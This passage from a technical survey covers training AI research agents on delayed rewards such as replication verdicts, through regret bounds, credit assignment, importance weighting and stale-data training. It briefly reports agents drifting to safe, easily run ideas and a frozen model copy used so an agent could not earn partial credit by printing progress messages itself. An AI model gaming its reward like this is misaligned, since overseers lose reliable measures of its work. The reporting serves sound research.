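In the adversarial version of the model, the cost of each decision may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the way decisions lead to new situations stays the same. This version would apply if replicators kept changing what they accept. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour proved the first regret bounds for this version with delayed feedback in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020). When the agent sees only the costs of its own decisions, their bound grows with (T + D)^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes and D is again the total delay.

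*Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to √(T + D), the same growth as for bandits. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that sees every loss immediately. As with Exp3, the square root comes from choosing the best size for the policy updates.

In *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved the first bound that grows at the best possible rate in S, A, T and D together. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column applies the delay term to the four-step example, scaled so that each claim is worth at most 1.

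| Result | Regret without delay | Added by delay | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 2020 | S√A × T^(2/3) | H² × D^(2/3) | 310,000 |
| Upper bound, 2022 | HS√(AT) | H(SA)^(1/4) × √D | 12,900 |
| Upper bound, 2026 | H^(5/2) × √(SAT) | H³√D | 74,400 |
| Lower bound | H√(SAT) | H√D | 4,650 |

The lower bound's delay term is the same 4,650 as for a bandit, so in the worst case that the theory can establish, having several decisions per claim does not make the lag more harmful. The upper bounds are larger because they include factors of H, S and A. The 2026 bound is worse than the 2022 bound in this small example, and its delay term is smaller only when S × A exceeds H^8, which is 65,536 here. An agent that distinguishes thousands of situations could easily exceed that threshold.

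Kulkarni and colleagues also found a use for delay in a problem that originally had none. Their agent waits to evaluate a policy so that it can use later episodes to estimate how often the policy reaches each situation. The policy changes slowly enough that the delay adds no more to regret than the estimation errors already do.

All of these results assume that a separate loss or reward eventually arrives for each step, but a replication verdict gives only one number for the whole episode.

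### One verdict for 100 decisions

A verdict of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. A verdict carries 0.97 bits on average if 60% of claims replicate, and 0.29 bits if 5% do. Picking out the best combination of 100 yes-or-no decisions takes 100 bits, so no method could do it with fewer than 100 verdicts unless it had other information.

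In practice it takes many more. Suppose that making all 100 decisions well raises a claim's chance of replicating from 30% to 70%, and that each contributes an equal 0.4 percentage points. The agent can study all the decisions with the same claims by varying them at random, but it still needs about 250,000 verdicts before the effect of any one decision reaches two standard errors. At 200 claims a month, this would take about a century. If a single decision raised the chance by 20 points, 100 verdicts would be enough.

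Language models are trained with rewards of this kind. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that ordinary pretraining measures an error on every token (a word or part of a word), whereas reinforcement learning often gives one success-or-failure score after hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that common reinforcement learning methods yield roughly one bit per episode, and recommends training fewer parameters for that reason. A model that already has useful behaviors may need only a few bits to choose among them, which is much easier than learning 100 decisions from scratch.

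*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest theoretical model to a replication verdict. The agent sees one success or failure per episode. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of the episode's features, such as which option the agent chose in each situation. The agent estimates the weights by logistic regression and favours combinations of features it has rarely tried. They prove that its regret grows with √T, as it does with a reward at every step. But their bound also grows faster than the cube of the number of features, so it is not very informative for an agent with 100 decisions and 12,000 claims.

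### Does the agent need a score for each step?

In theory, the answer depends on what data the agent has. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) covers an agent that learns from a fixed set of past episodes. If the set includes enough examples of the decisions a better policy would make, final outcomes are as informative as step-by-step scores, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Those factors can be large, since the paper's bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is a million for 100 steps.

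An agent that has to find good decisions for itself may do far worse. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of features. With a reward at each step, it grows only with the square of the number of features. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when the possible policies lead to a limited variety of situations. A research agent that explores new methods cannot assume that this condition holds.

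Scores for parts of an episode are a compromise. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into m equal segments. If the agent sees the total reward for each segment, using more segments hardly helps. If it sees only a yes or no, more segments can help enormously, because regret in the worst case includes a factor of about

exp(H × r / 2m),

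where r is the most that one step can change the log-odds of a yes. With 100 steps and r = 0.1, the factor is 148 for one verdict on the whole episode, 3.5 for four segments and 1.6 for ten.

The reason is that a yes-or-no verdict carries little information when it is nearly always the same. If almost every claim fails, a slightly better design rarely changes the verdict. When success rates are between 40% and 60%, as in the running example, verdicts are already close to their most informative, so an agent would gain much less from segment scores than these factors suggest. Segment scores would help most with ambitious claims that seldom replicate.

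### Dividing the credit among steps

Another approach is to train a model to divide up the final reward. An early example is *RUDDER* (2018). According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), RUDDER works in two stages:

1. A neural network reads the sequence of situations and actions and learns to predict the episode's total reward.
2. The method splits the predicted total into a contribution from each step, and the agent learns from these contributions as if they were immediate rewards.

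On an artificial task, RUDDER needed about 10% more training when the reward came 50 steps late than when it came 10 steps late. A standard method that credits every step with the final reward needed nearly seven times as much. These delays were steps within an episode. RUDDER does not make replication verdicts arrive sooner, and it needs many completed episodes with known rewards before its predictions are useful.

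Many later methods assume that an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, as *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) does. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) estimates the reward for each step by least squares, treating each episode as one equation. A sum often describes research poorly, because one bad decision can ruin a claim.

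Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of replicating if both its design and its analysis are sound, and a 20% chance otherwise. A sound analysis then raises the average success rate by 6 percentage points if one design in ten is sound, and by 54 points if nine in ten are. How much credit analysis deserves therefore depends on how good the agent's designs are. An agent that has improved its designs over the last nine months will still be receiving replication results for its earlier, poorer ones, and will undervalue careful analysis.

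Step-level scoring, also called process supervision, avoids this inference by judging each step directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained models to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. Models trained on step-level judgements did better than those trained on final outcomes, whether the training data contained one solution per problem or 200. Some of the advantage came from catching solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the answer alone would pass. A replication gate would similarly give full credit to a false claim that replicates by luck.

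This works if someone can tell whether a step is sound when the agent takes it, which is often possible in mathematics. In empirical research, it may become clear that a dataset was unsuitable only when the replication fails. A reviewer's guess before then has the same weaknesses as other early signals.

Jia and colleagues show that a principled alternative is to score each action by how much it changes the expected final reward compared with the policy's usual choice. An agent could estimate this by completing the claim many times from the same point and counting the successes. With 20 completions for each of 100 steps, scoring one claim would require 2,000 replications, which is ten months' worth in the running example.

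### Training on the results of experiments

Two recent projects trained research agents on rewards that arrived quickly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. They used the scores to train Qwen3-30B, a language model that proposed the ideas.

In one task, the model suggested ways to train a small language model to solve math problems, and the reward was that model's accuracy on a validation set. In the other, it suggested ways to pretrain a small language model within 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the final error. Ideas that failed to run scored 0. In each round, the model proposed a group of ideas, and the training algorithm raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

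| | Mathematics | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
| Graphics processors per idea | 1 | 8 |
| Rounds | 40 | 68 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Best reward in a round | no clear rise | no clear rise |

The average improved because the model learned to propose simple ideas that ran reliably. In the pretraining task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of two common techniques, and by the last round 119 were. The model also wrote shorter reasoning before each idea, probably because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas that failed to run. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the first few rounds.

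Part of the problem was the learning method. The best ideas did improve when the researchers did no training and instead gave stronger models the results of earlier ideas and asked for new ones. Accuracy on the mathematics task reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem.

A replication-gated reward would also push the agent towards safe ideas, perhaps more strongly, because unlike accuracy, it is no higher for a very good idea than for an acceptable one. If the operator also scored unfinished replications as 0, the agent would learn to avoid ideas that are hard to replicate, just as Qwen learned to avoid ideas that were hard to run.

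### When quick experiments get too much weight

Experiments take different lengths of time, and training systems often update the agent as soon as some results are in. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that updating this early can teach an agent to prefer fast solutions to slower, better ones. On one text classification task, their agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65.

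Their explanation is a matter of counting. If the agent chooses action x with probability π(x) and the action takes time t(x), they estimate that a training period of length P yields about

π(x) × P / t(x)

results for that action. An action that takes nine times as long therefore gets a ninth of the influence on training. Their correction, the duration-aware gradient, multiplies each update by the time the action took, so that t(x) cancels out.

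Yang and colleagues tested this on 12 machine learning competition tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, training it separately on each task for one to three days. The correction improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%. In one example, the corrected agent found a slower method that scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the uncorrected agent.

They gained much more, 22.06%, by giving partial credit for progress. A frozen copy of the model added print statements to the agent's code, and the agent earned 0.1 for each stage the program completed, such as loading the data or training a model. Programs that failed at the start scored −10, and valid solutions received their actual test score. Freezing the copy made it harder for the agent to earn credit by printing the messages itself. The partial credit doesn't measure how well a program did the work at each stage, so it helps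 mainly with basic errors.

Whether replication verdicts need the duration correction depends on how the operator assigns the work. Suppose 50 teams do only one-month replications and another 50 only nine-month ones. In nine months, the first group delivers 450 verdicts and the second delivers 50. Counting each slow verdict nine times restores the balance but makes the updates noisier. If all 100 teams instead take their next claim at random from a shared queue that is half fast and half slow, they deliver equal numbers of both kinds in the long run, and the correction would give the slow claims nine times too much influence.

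In either case, no slow verdicts exist for the first nine months, so there is nothing to reweight. An agent that updates on whatever verdicts have arrived could abandon slow claims before receiving a verdict on any of them. Its developers could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its claims for slow work.

### From minutes to months

The agents in both projects received their rewards soon enough to revise their policies many times. So did Faraday, the agent trained on replication tasks. The number of rewards is not the main obstacle for a replication-gated agent, because Qwen3-30B learned from about 10,200 ideas in the mathematics task and 8,700 in the pretraining task, both fewer than the 12,000 claims in the running example.

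Delay adds up over successive revisions. Si and colleagues ran 40 rounds in one task and 68 in the other, training the model on each round's results before it generated the next round's ideas. If each round's results took nine months to arrive, the same training would take 30 years for the first task and 51 for the second.

Six revisions can be enough for a bandit because it has only a few success rates to estimate. Training a language model usually takes many small changes, since each batch of rewards shows only which of the model's current behaviors worked better than others. An agent that makes large changes after each batch needs fewer rounds but risks overreacting to chance results. If it keeps revising its policy while it waits for verdicts, for instance by learning from partial credit, every verdict will be about a claim that an earlier policy produced.

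## How can an agent learn from verdicts on claims made by its earlier versions?

An agent can learn from these verdicts by weighting each one by how likely its current version is to make the same claim. For long claims, even small changes to the model make the weights unreliable. After months of training or a switch to a new model, the verdicts are usually more useful as evidence about which kinds of claims replicate.

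### Why a correct verdict can mislead an update

Suppose the agent tests each claim with either a careful design, which gives a 60% chance of replication, or a quick design, which gives 40%. The agent used the careful design for 20% of its claims nine months ago and uses it for 80% now.

A bandit algorithm that keeps a success rate for each design can use today's verdicts unchanged. A policy-gradient method, by contrast, adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, and it estimates that direction from the rewards of the model's own actions. The old claims replicate 44% of the time, but the current policy's claims would replicate 56% of the time. Four fifths of the verdicts concern a design that the agent now seldom uses.

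### The importance-weighted gradient

Let y be everything the agent writes in producing a claim, and r(y) the chance that the claim replicates. The current policy produces y with probability π(y), and the policy that filed the claim did so with probability μ(y). The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible y. Its gradient follows in three steps:

1. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y) r(y).
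2. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y), this equals the sum of π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y), which is an average over the current policy's claims.
3. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) gives the sum of μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × r(y) ∇ln π(y), which is an average over the old policy's claims.

The ratio π(y)/μ(y) is the importance weight. In the example, a careful claim has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a quick one has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted success rate is 0.2 × 4 × 60% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 40% = 56%, which is correct for the current policy.

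The weighted gradient is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many batches of claims, though any one batch can be far off. Step 3 requires μ(y) to be above zero wherever π(y) is, because if the old policy would never have run a certain kind of simulation, there are no verdicts on claims from it to reweight. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) adds that both policies must face the same distribution of prompts, which for a research agent means the same mix of questions. The chance that a given claim replicates must also stay the same.

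### Why the weights fail for long claims

A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a claim is the product of one ratio per token. For a claim of 10,000 tokens, the weight is about 0.00005 if the current policy gives each token 0.999 times its old probability, and about 22,000 if it gives each token 1.001 times its old probability.

The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

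(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that one can extract from old data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size. In the two-design example, the effective sample size is 31% of the number of verdicts.

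*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) shows that if the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective share of the sample is e^(−σ²). The table applies this formula to the 1,800 verdicts that the agent in the running example receives in nine months.

| Standard deviation of log-weights | Same, per token (10,000 tokens) | Effective share | Effective verdicts out of 1,800 |
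|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 37% | about 660 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2% | about 33 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01% | less than 1 |

A real batch always has an effective size of at least 1, so the last row means a single claim would usually dominate the update. The second column assumes that the ratios of different tokens are independent, so the variance of the log-weight grows in proportion to the length of the text (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*). A typical change of 3% in each token's probability is therefore enough to make nine months of verdicts almost worthless for this purpose.

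Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a less pessimistic criterion. They prove that accurate estimation takes about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ. If the log-weights are normal with standard deviation σ, D is σ²/2, so a standard deviation of 3 requires about 90 samples. But the divergence adds up with each token. At 0.001 per token, a 10,000-token claim has a divergence of 10 and would require about 22,000 verdicts, more than the agent receives in five years.

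### Limiting the weights

Weighting each token by its own ratio alone avoids extreme products. This corrects for how often the current policy would choose that token after the same preceding text, but not for how often it would have written that text. If the agent now picks better datasets, for example, the token weights on its analysis steps still reflect analyses of the old datasets. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *FlashREINFORCE* that the resulting error is at most proportional to the square of the policy change summed over the whole text.

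They therefore reject an entire output if the probabilities of its tokens have changed too much on average. The rule ignores the reward, so it does not directly favour successes. It is practical but has no guarantee for long claims. At 10,000 tokens, their bound is informative only if the average divergence is below about 0.00000001 per token, whereas their experiments used thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01.

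Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. They prove that this is unbiased and has lower variance than the whole-text weight, because it leaves out the ratios for later tokens. The proof requires each step's score to reflect how the current policy would continue. But a replication verdict depends partly on later steps taken by the old policy, so using it as the score brings back some bias.

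Truncation sets a maximum for the weights. With a maximum of 2 in the two-design example, careful claims count half as much as they should. If the agent divides by the sum of the weights, its estimate of the success rate falls from the correct 56% to 53%, but the effective sample size rises from 31% to 42%. Truncation has added bias and reduced variance. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that cap large weights and others that drop the data with those weights, for single tokens or whole responses.

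Clipping, as commonly used in language-model training, ignores a well-rewarded token if it has already become much more likely under the policy, and a poorly rewarded one if it has already become much less likely. Clipping and capping large weights both have the most effect where the policy has changed most. A cap therefore reduces the influence of evidence about actions the agent has recently become much more likely to take.

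### Convergence with stale data

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, prove how delay affects training when a method caps the weights. An earlier analysis, *GAC* (2026), had left the bias from stale data as an unspecified term. In He and colleagues' system, the model gives a group of answers to each question. If a group's average weight exceeds 1 + ε, the method scales all its weights down by the same factor until the average equals 1 + ε. (A research agent would have to file several claims on each question to form such groups.)

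Let N be the number of updates, η the step size and τ a constant delay, counted in updates. Apart from constants, the average squared size of the gradient is at most

1/(ηN) + (1 + ε)η + (1 + ε)³ η⁴τ⁴ / ln²(1 + 2ε).

A small gradient means that no small change to the policy would improve it much, though a very different policy might still be better. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and the second comes from noise. The third is the cost of delay, which He and colleagues derive as follows:

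1. Without a cap, the weighted gradient is unbiased for the current policy at any delay, so delay adds bias only through the cap.
2. That bias is at most proportional to the weight that the cap removes, which the KL divergence between the two policies limits.
3. The divergence grows at most with the square of the distance that the parameters have moved. In τ updates they move a distance on the order of ητ, so the bias is on the order of η²τ². The bound contains its square.

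With a fixed cap and the best step size, delay adds a term on the order of (τ/N)^(4/5), where τ is the lag measured in updates and N is the total number of updates. Updating more often raises τ and N by the same factor, so the delay term depends only on the lag's share of the project. It is about 0.22 for a nine-month lag in a 60-month project. More frequent updates reduce only the ordinary term, 1/√N, which falls from 0.13 with monthly updates to 0.009 with 12,000 updates.

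By also adjusting the cap, He and colleagues can keep the no-delay rate for delays of up to about N^(3/8) updates. For N = 12,000, that limit is about 34 updates, far below the delay of 1,800 in the running example.

### When the returning verdicts are not a fair sample

The theorem assumes that delay makes data older but doesn't bias which data come back. He and colleagues consider this assumption natural for large systems that collect every response. They exclude systems that drop slow responses, because dropping them favours short responses.

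If successes and failures arrive at different speeds, replication verdicts violate the assumption that delay does not depend on the outcome. Importance weights do not correct the resulting bias, because they adjust for the chance that a policy makes a claim, not for the chance that its verdict arrives. If the policy has not changed, every weight is 1 and the full bias remains.

The main danger, as when an agent ranks strategies, is that failures are missing from the data more often for one type of claim, which would make training favour that type.

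Li and colleagues recommend forming batches independently of outcomes. Scoring every claim at a fixed deadline does this if all the verdicts have arrived by then. To account for replications that never finish, the agent could also divide each verdict's weight by the chance that its replication would be completed. If replicators finish 80% of surveys and 20% of laboratory experiments, a survey verdict would count 1.25 times and a laboratory verdict five times. Like the earlier correction by claim type, this requires completion to be unrelated to the outcome within each type. The extra weights further reduce the effective sample size.

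### What to record with each claim

Calculating an importance weight requires the probability that the old policy gave each token, so the agent should save these probabilities when it files the claim. Hu and colleagues warn that recalculating them later may give the wrong values, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities. Li and colleagues measured the difference for a model that generated text at reduced numerical precision. On long responses, the difference in log-probability totaled 8.9, enough to change a whole-response weight by a factor of about 7,000.

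The old model may also be gone. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, study systems that need the training software's own probabilities under the old version, so that they can separate numerical differences from changes in the policy. They describe three solutions:

- keep copies of old versions and reload them when necessary;
- run a separate model that calculates the probabilities while training continues;
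- pause generation and calculate them before the old version disappears.

With a nine-month lag, the simplest plan is to calculate everything when a claim is filed. At four bytes per token, the probabilities for a 10,000-token claim take up 40 kilobytes, and the probabilities for all 12,000 claims take up about 480 megabytes, whereas one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

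The record must also include the exact tokens, because tokenizing the text again can produce different ones. It needs the sampling settings too, because many systems never sample the least likely tokens, so those tokens have a true probability of zero whatever probability the model assigns them. If the agent also drafts 20 claims and files the one with the best early results, the probability of filing that claim is no longer the probability of writing it.

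### When a different model takes over

Developers may replace the model altogether during a lag. The table compares what they can do with a verdict on the old model's claim.

| Use of the verdict | What must stay constant |
|---|---|
| Reweight it | The mix of questions, the available actions and the chance that a given claim replicates |
| Train a predictor of replication | The relation between a claim's features and its chance of replicating |
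| Train the new model on the claim | The value of the old model's methods as examples |
| Keep the claim and verdict in memory | The truth of the finding and the conditions under which it holds |
| Discard it | Nothing, if the decision to discard is unrelated to the outcome |

Reweighting is the most demanding approach. Two separately trained models will usually differ by far more than 3% per token, and they may not divide text into the same tokens. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they trained pairs of models on each other's answers to mathematics problems. They replaced the exact weight with a compatibility score, which compares the average log-probability per token under each model. Their method ignores answers that score 0.8 or less and gives the rest a weight of at most 1.

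For the 10,000-token claim described above, this score would be 0.999, while the exact weight would be 0.00005. The score therefore filters out unfamiliar answers but does not correct for the change of policy. With this score, stored answers from another model's finished training run still raised average test scores by 1.8 percentage points over ordinary training. Each model used the other's answers only on problems where all eight of its own attempts had failed, because it had no successes to learn from there.

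Discarding verdicts on earlier versions' claims is safe but can waste nearly all verdicts. If developers replace the model every 12 months and verdicts take nine months, only a quarter of the verdicts arrive while the model that made the claim is still in use, and none do if developers replace it every nine months.

### Predicting replication from a claim's features

A predictor trained on old claims and their verdicts can learn which features, such as a large sample or a test on held-out data, are associated with successful replication. It can then score the current policy's claims immediately, and those scores serve as rewards. Because the current policy made the claims, the update needs no importance weights, but any error in the predictor becomes an error in the reward.

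*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI systems developed with data from the SCORE programme failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science then held a public competition with three rounds, the first two using outcomes from SCORE. No team beat an uninformative baseline in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In that round, 78% of the claims that teams rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

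The third round tested predictions on claims from a different source. COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers 41 claims from a project on health behaviour, where the replication rate was 46% instead of 55%. The top and bottom fifths still differed, at 61% and 29%, but only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline, and the most confident predictions were too optimistic. The ranking held up better than the probabilities, which is encouraging for an agent that mainly needs to know which of its claims are better, but 41 claims is a small sample.

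Prediction may be easier in AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a system that picked the better of two research ideas 77% of the time and suggests using it as a reward model. As with other early signals, the operator would still have to replicate a random sample of new claims.

### Training on old claims, or remembering them

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved everything a model wrote during reinforcement learning and tried to retrain a fresh copy from this archive. When they repeated the original updates, accuracy on a mathematics test fell nearly to zero within 100 steps. With truncated importance weights, it dropped sharply after about 600 steps.

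According to Sheng and colleagues, subtracting a baseline can push the current model away from the slightly different model that produced the outputs, so the difference between them grows with each update. The baseline is the average reward, which the method subtracts to decide which outputs did better than expected. The subtraction has no effect on the average update when the outputs come from the current model itself.

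Supervised training worked much better. The copy learned to imitate all the saved outputs, correct or not, in their original order, and its accuracy closely followed the original's. On a set of logic puzzles, training only on the last of 1,000 batches reduced the gap to the original model from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9.

This method passes on what the old model had already learned, without using the rewards. A research agent's archive is less valuable if the policy that wrote it had not learned from any verdicts. The agent then has to use the verdicts to choose which claims to copy, and even the successful claims can be poor examples. In the two-design example, only 27% of the old policy's successful claims used the careful design. Imitating them would pull the current policy's use of that design down from 80% towards 27%.

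Old claims are better examples for a new model that lacks research training. *ROSS* (2026) reports that past outputs preserve behaviours that transfer to a model with a different starting point. Developers may not know which policy produced an old claim, but the method in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) can use scored examples from unidentified sources.

The agent can also keep claims and verdicts as records that any later model can read, which requires no probabilities or training. Each record should include the test conditions and the version of the model that made the claim, so that a later model can judge whether the claim failed because the idea was wrong or because the earlier model made a coding error.

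### What a late reward can still change

Once a policy is out of use, a reward for its claims can no longer change how it behaves. Adding the reward to its successor's score does not help either if the successor receives the same bonus whatever it does. The bonus then adds noise to the gradient without changing its average, because the sum of π(y) ∇ln π(y) over all y is zero. However, a payment held in escrow would still reach the operator, who could spend it on the training method that produced the successful model.

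The verdict can also guide the successor's choice of strategy. How much it helps depends on how far each strategy's success rate shifts from one model to the next. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, even thousands of old verdicts on a strategy carry no more information than about 24 new ones. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit is about 96.

Old verdicts are still useful at the start, because every new model waits nine months for its own first verdicts. Suppose the old model's best strategy led the others by 20 points, and the strategies' shifts between models are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. That strategy would still be better than any given alternative for the new model about 92% of the time. If the new model improves every strategy equally, the ranking does not change, and the old verdicts identify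 the best strategy as well as new ones would.

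## How stale can rewards be before training fails?

Language models have usually learned about as well from answers 256 to 1,024 updates old as from fresh ones when training included suitable corrections, but uncorrected training has collapsed with answers at most eight updates old. In all these experiments, the score for an answer was available soon after the model wrote it, and the oldest answers were less than a day old. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a verdict that arrives nine months late, but they suggest that the damage depends on how much the model has changed since writing the answer, not on elapsed time itself.

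### Training on slightly old answers

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes a batch of answers, a program scores them, and the training software updates the model before the next batch. A few very long answers can hold up the whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting some machines keep writing answers while others update the model. As a result, the model changes slightly between writing an answer and learning from it. Staleness is the number of updates in between.

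*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that some game data came from a policy an hour or more old, and that staler data slowed training considerably. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), researchers deliberately delayed the data. Performance suffered little until the data were about eight rounds old, if the method calculated importance weights using the policy that generated the data and limited the size of each update using a more recent one.

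Most of the newer experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. Like the method that trained Qwen3-30B on research ideas, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, which here is several answers to the same question. The tasks are mostly mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

### Lags of a few updates

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with different limits on staleness. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related model, whose final accuracy fell with every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

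Li and colleagues divide staleness into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while the model is writing an answer, and waiting staleness after the answer is finished. In their runs, the model wrote answers faster than training could use them, so finished answers piled up. Their method, PACE, discards the surplus. It is more likely to drop answers that have waited long, or that were written over many model updates and contain text whose probability has changed a lot.

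Qwen3-8B averaged 41.1% accuracy on six mathematics tests after ordinary training on fresh answers, 36.3% after uncorrected asynchronous training and 41.3% after PACE. For a smaller model that could also run code, the corresponding figures were 45.1%, 29.2% and 47.9%.

If a claim takes hours to write and nine months to replicate, almost all of its staleness comes from waiting. Discarding surplus claims could shorten a queue for replicators, but not the replication itself.

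Training can also collapse with a lag of eight updates. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics and sent the updated model to the machines that generate answers after either every update or every eighth. With eight updates between transfers, plain GRPO collapsed at step 429 and a variant called GSPO at step 424. Their correction, the staleness-adaptive trust region, tightens the clipping limit for the tenth of tokens whose probability has changed most. The tighter limit applies only to updates that would increase that change.

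The best version combined this correction with GSPO and a technique that routes each token through the same internal components in training as in generation. It scored 35.8% on a competition test at a lag of one and 34.8% at a lag of eight. Plain GSPO's best scores were 32.3% and 31.5%. The test has only 30 questions, with eight attempts at each, so differences of three points could be due to chance. The plain methods also collapsed late in training, which is clearer evidence of a difference.

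### Lags of hundreds of updates

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, stored each answer and trained on it 256 updates later. Plain GRPO did not collapse, but it learned less. When they removed clipping, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as with fresh answers, and then collapsed. The old answers therefore still contained useful information, and clipping had discarded some of it.

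Clipping tends to ignore the tokens the model was least certain about. Many are words such as "thus" or "verify" that begin a step of reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 0.05% of tokens with fresh answers and 1.22% with stale ones.

Zheng and colleagues' method, M2PO, clips more selectively. It squares the logarithm of each token's probability ratio and averages these squares over the batch. If the average exceeds 0.04, it drops the most extreme of the tokens that clipping could affect until the average is within that limit. With stale answers, M2PO dropped only 0.06% of tokens.

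*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) went further. In its method, μ-GRPO, the model writes a very large set of answers and trains on them for 1,024 updates, and then the updated model writes a new set. The method loosens the clipping limit and discards a below-average answer if any of its tokens has become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as before. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests for some of the models in both studies.

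| Study and model | Staleness | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, stale answers | Corrected, stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 256 | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 256 | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | up to 1,024 | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
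| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | up to 1,024 | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| Tian and colleagues, DeepSeek-7B | up to 1,024 | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

The two studies used different sets of tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable. "Fresh" here means up to about four updates old.

Tian and colleagues also varied how often the model generated new answers during 4,096 updates. Accuracy was 48.0% with four sets of answers, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one, which came entirely from the original model.

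M2PO has done less well in other researchers' experiments. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, it scored 38.8%, between uncorrected asynchronous training and training on fresh answers, although their lags were far shorter than 256 updates. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) reports that at a staleness of 32, M2PO's accuracy peaked and then declined, while TETPO's kept improving.

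### Why training collapses

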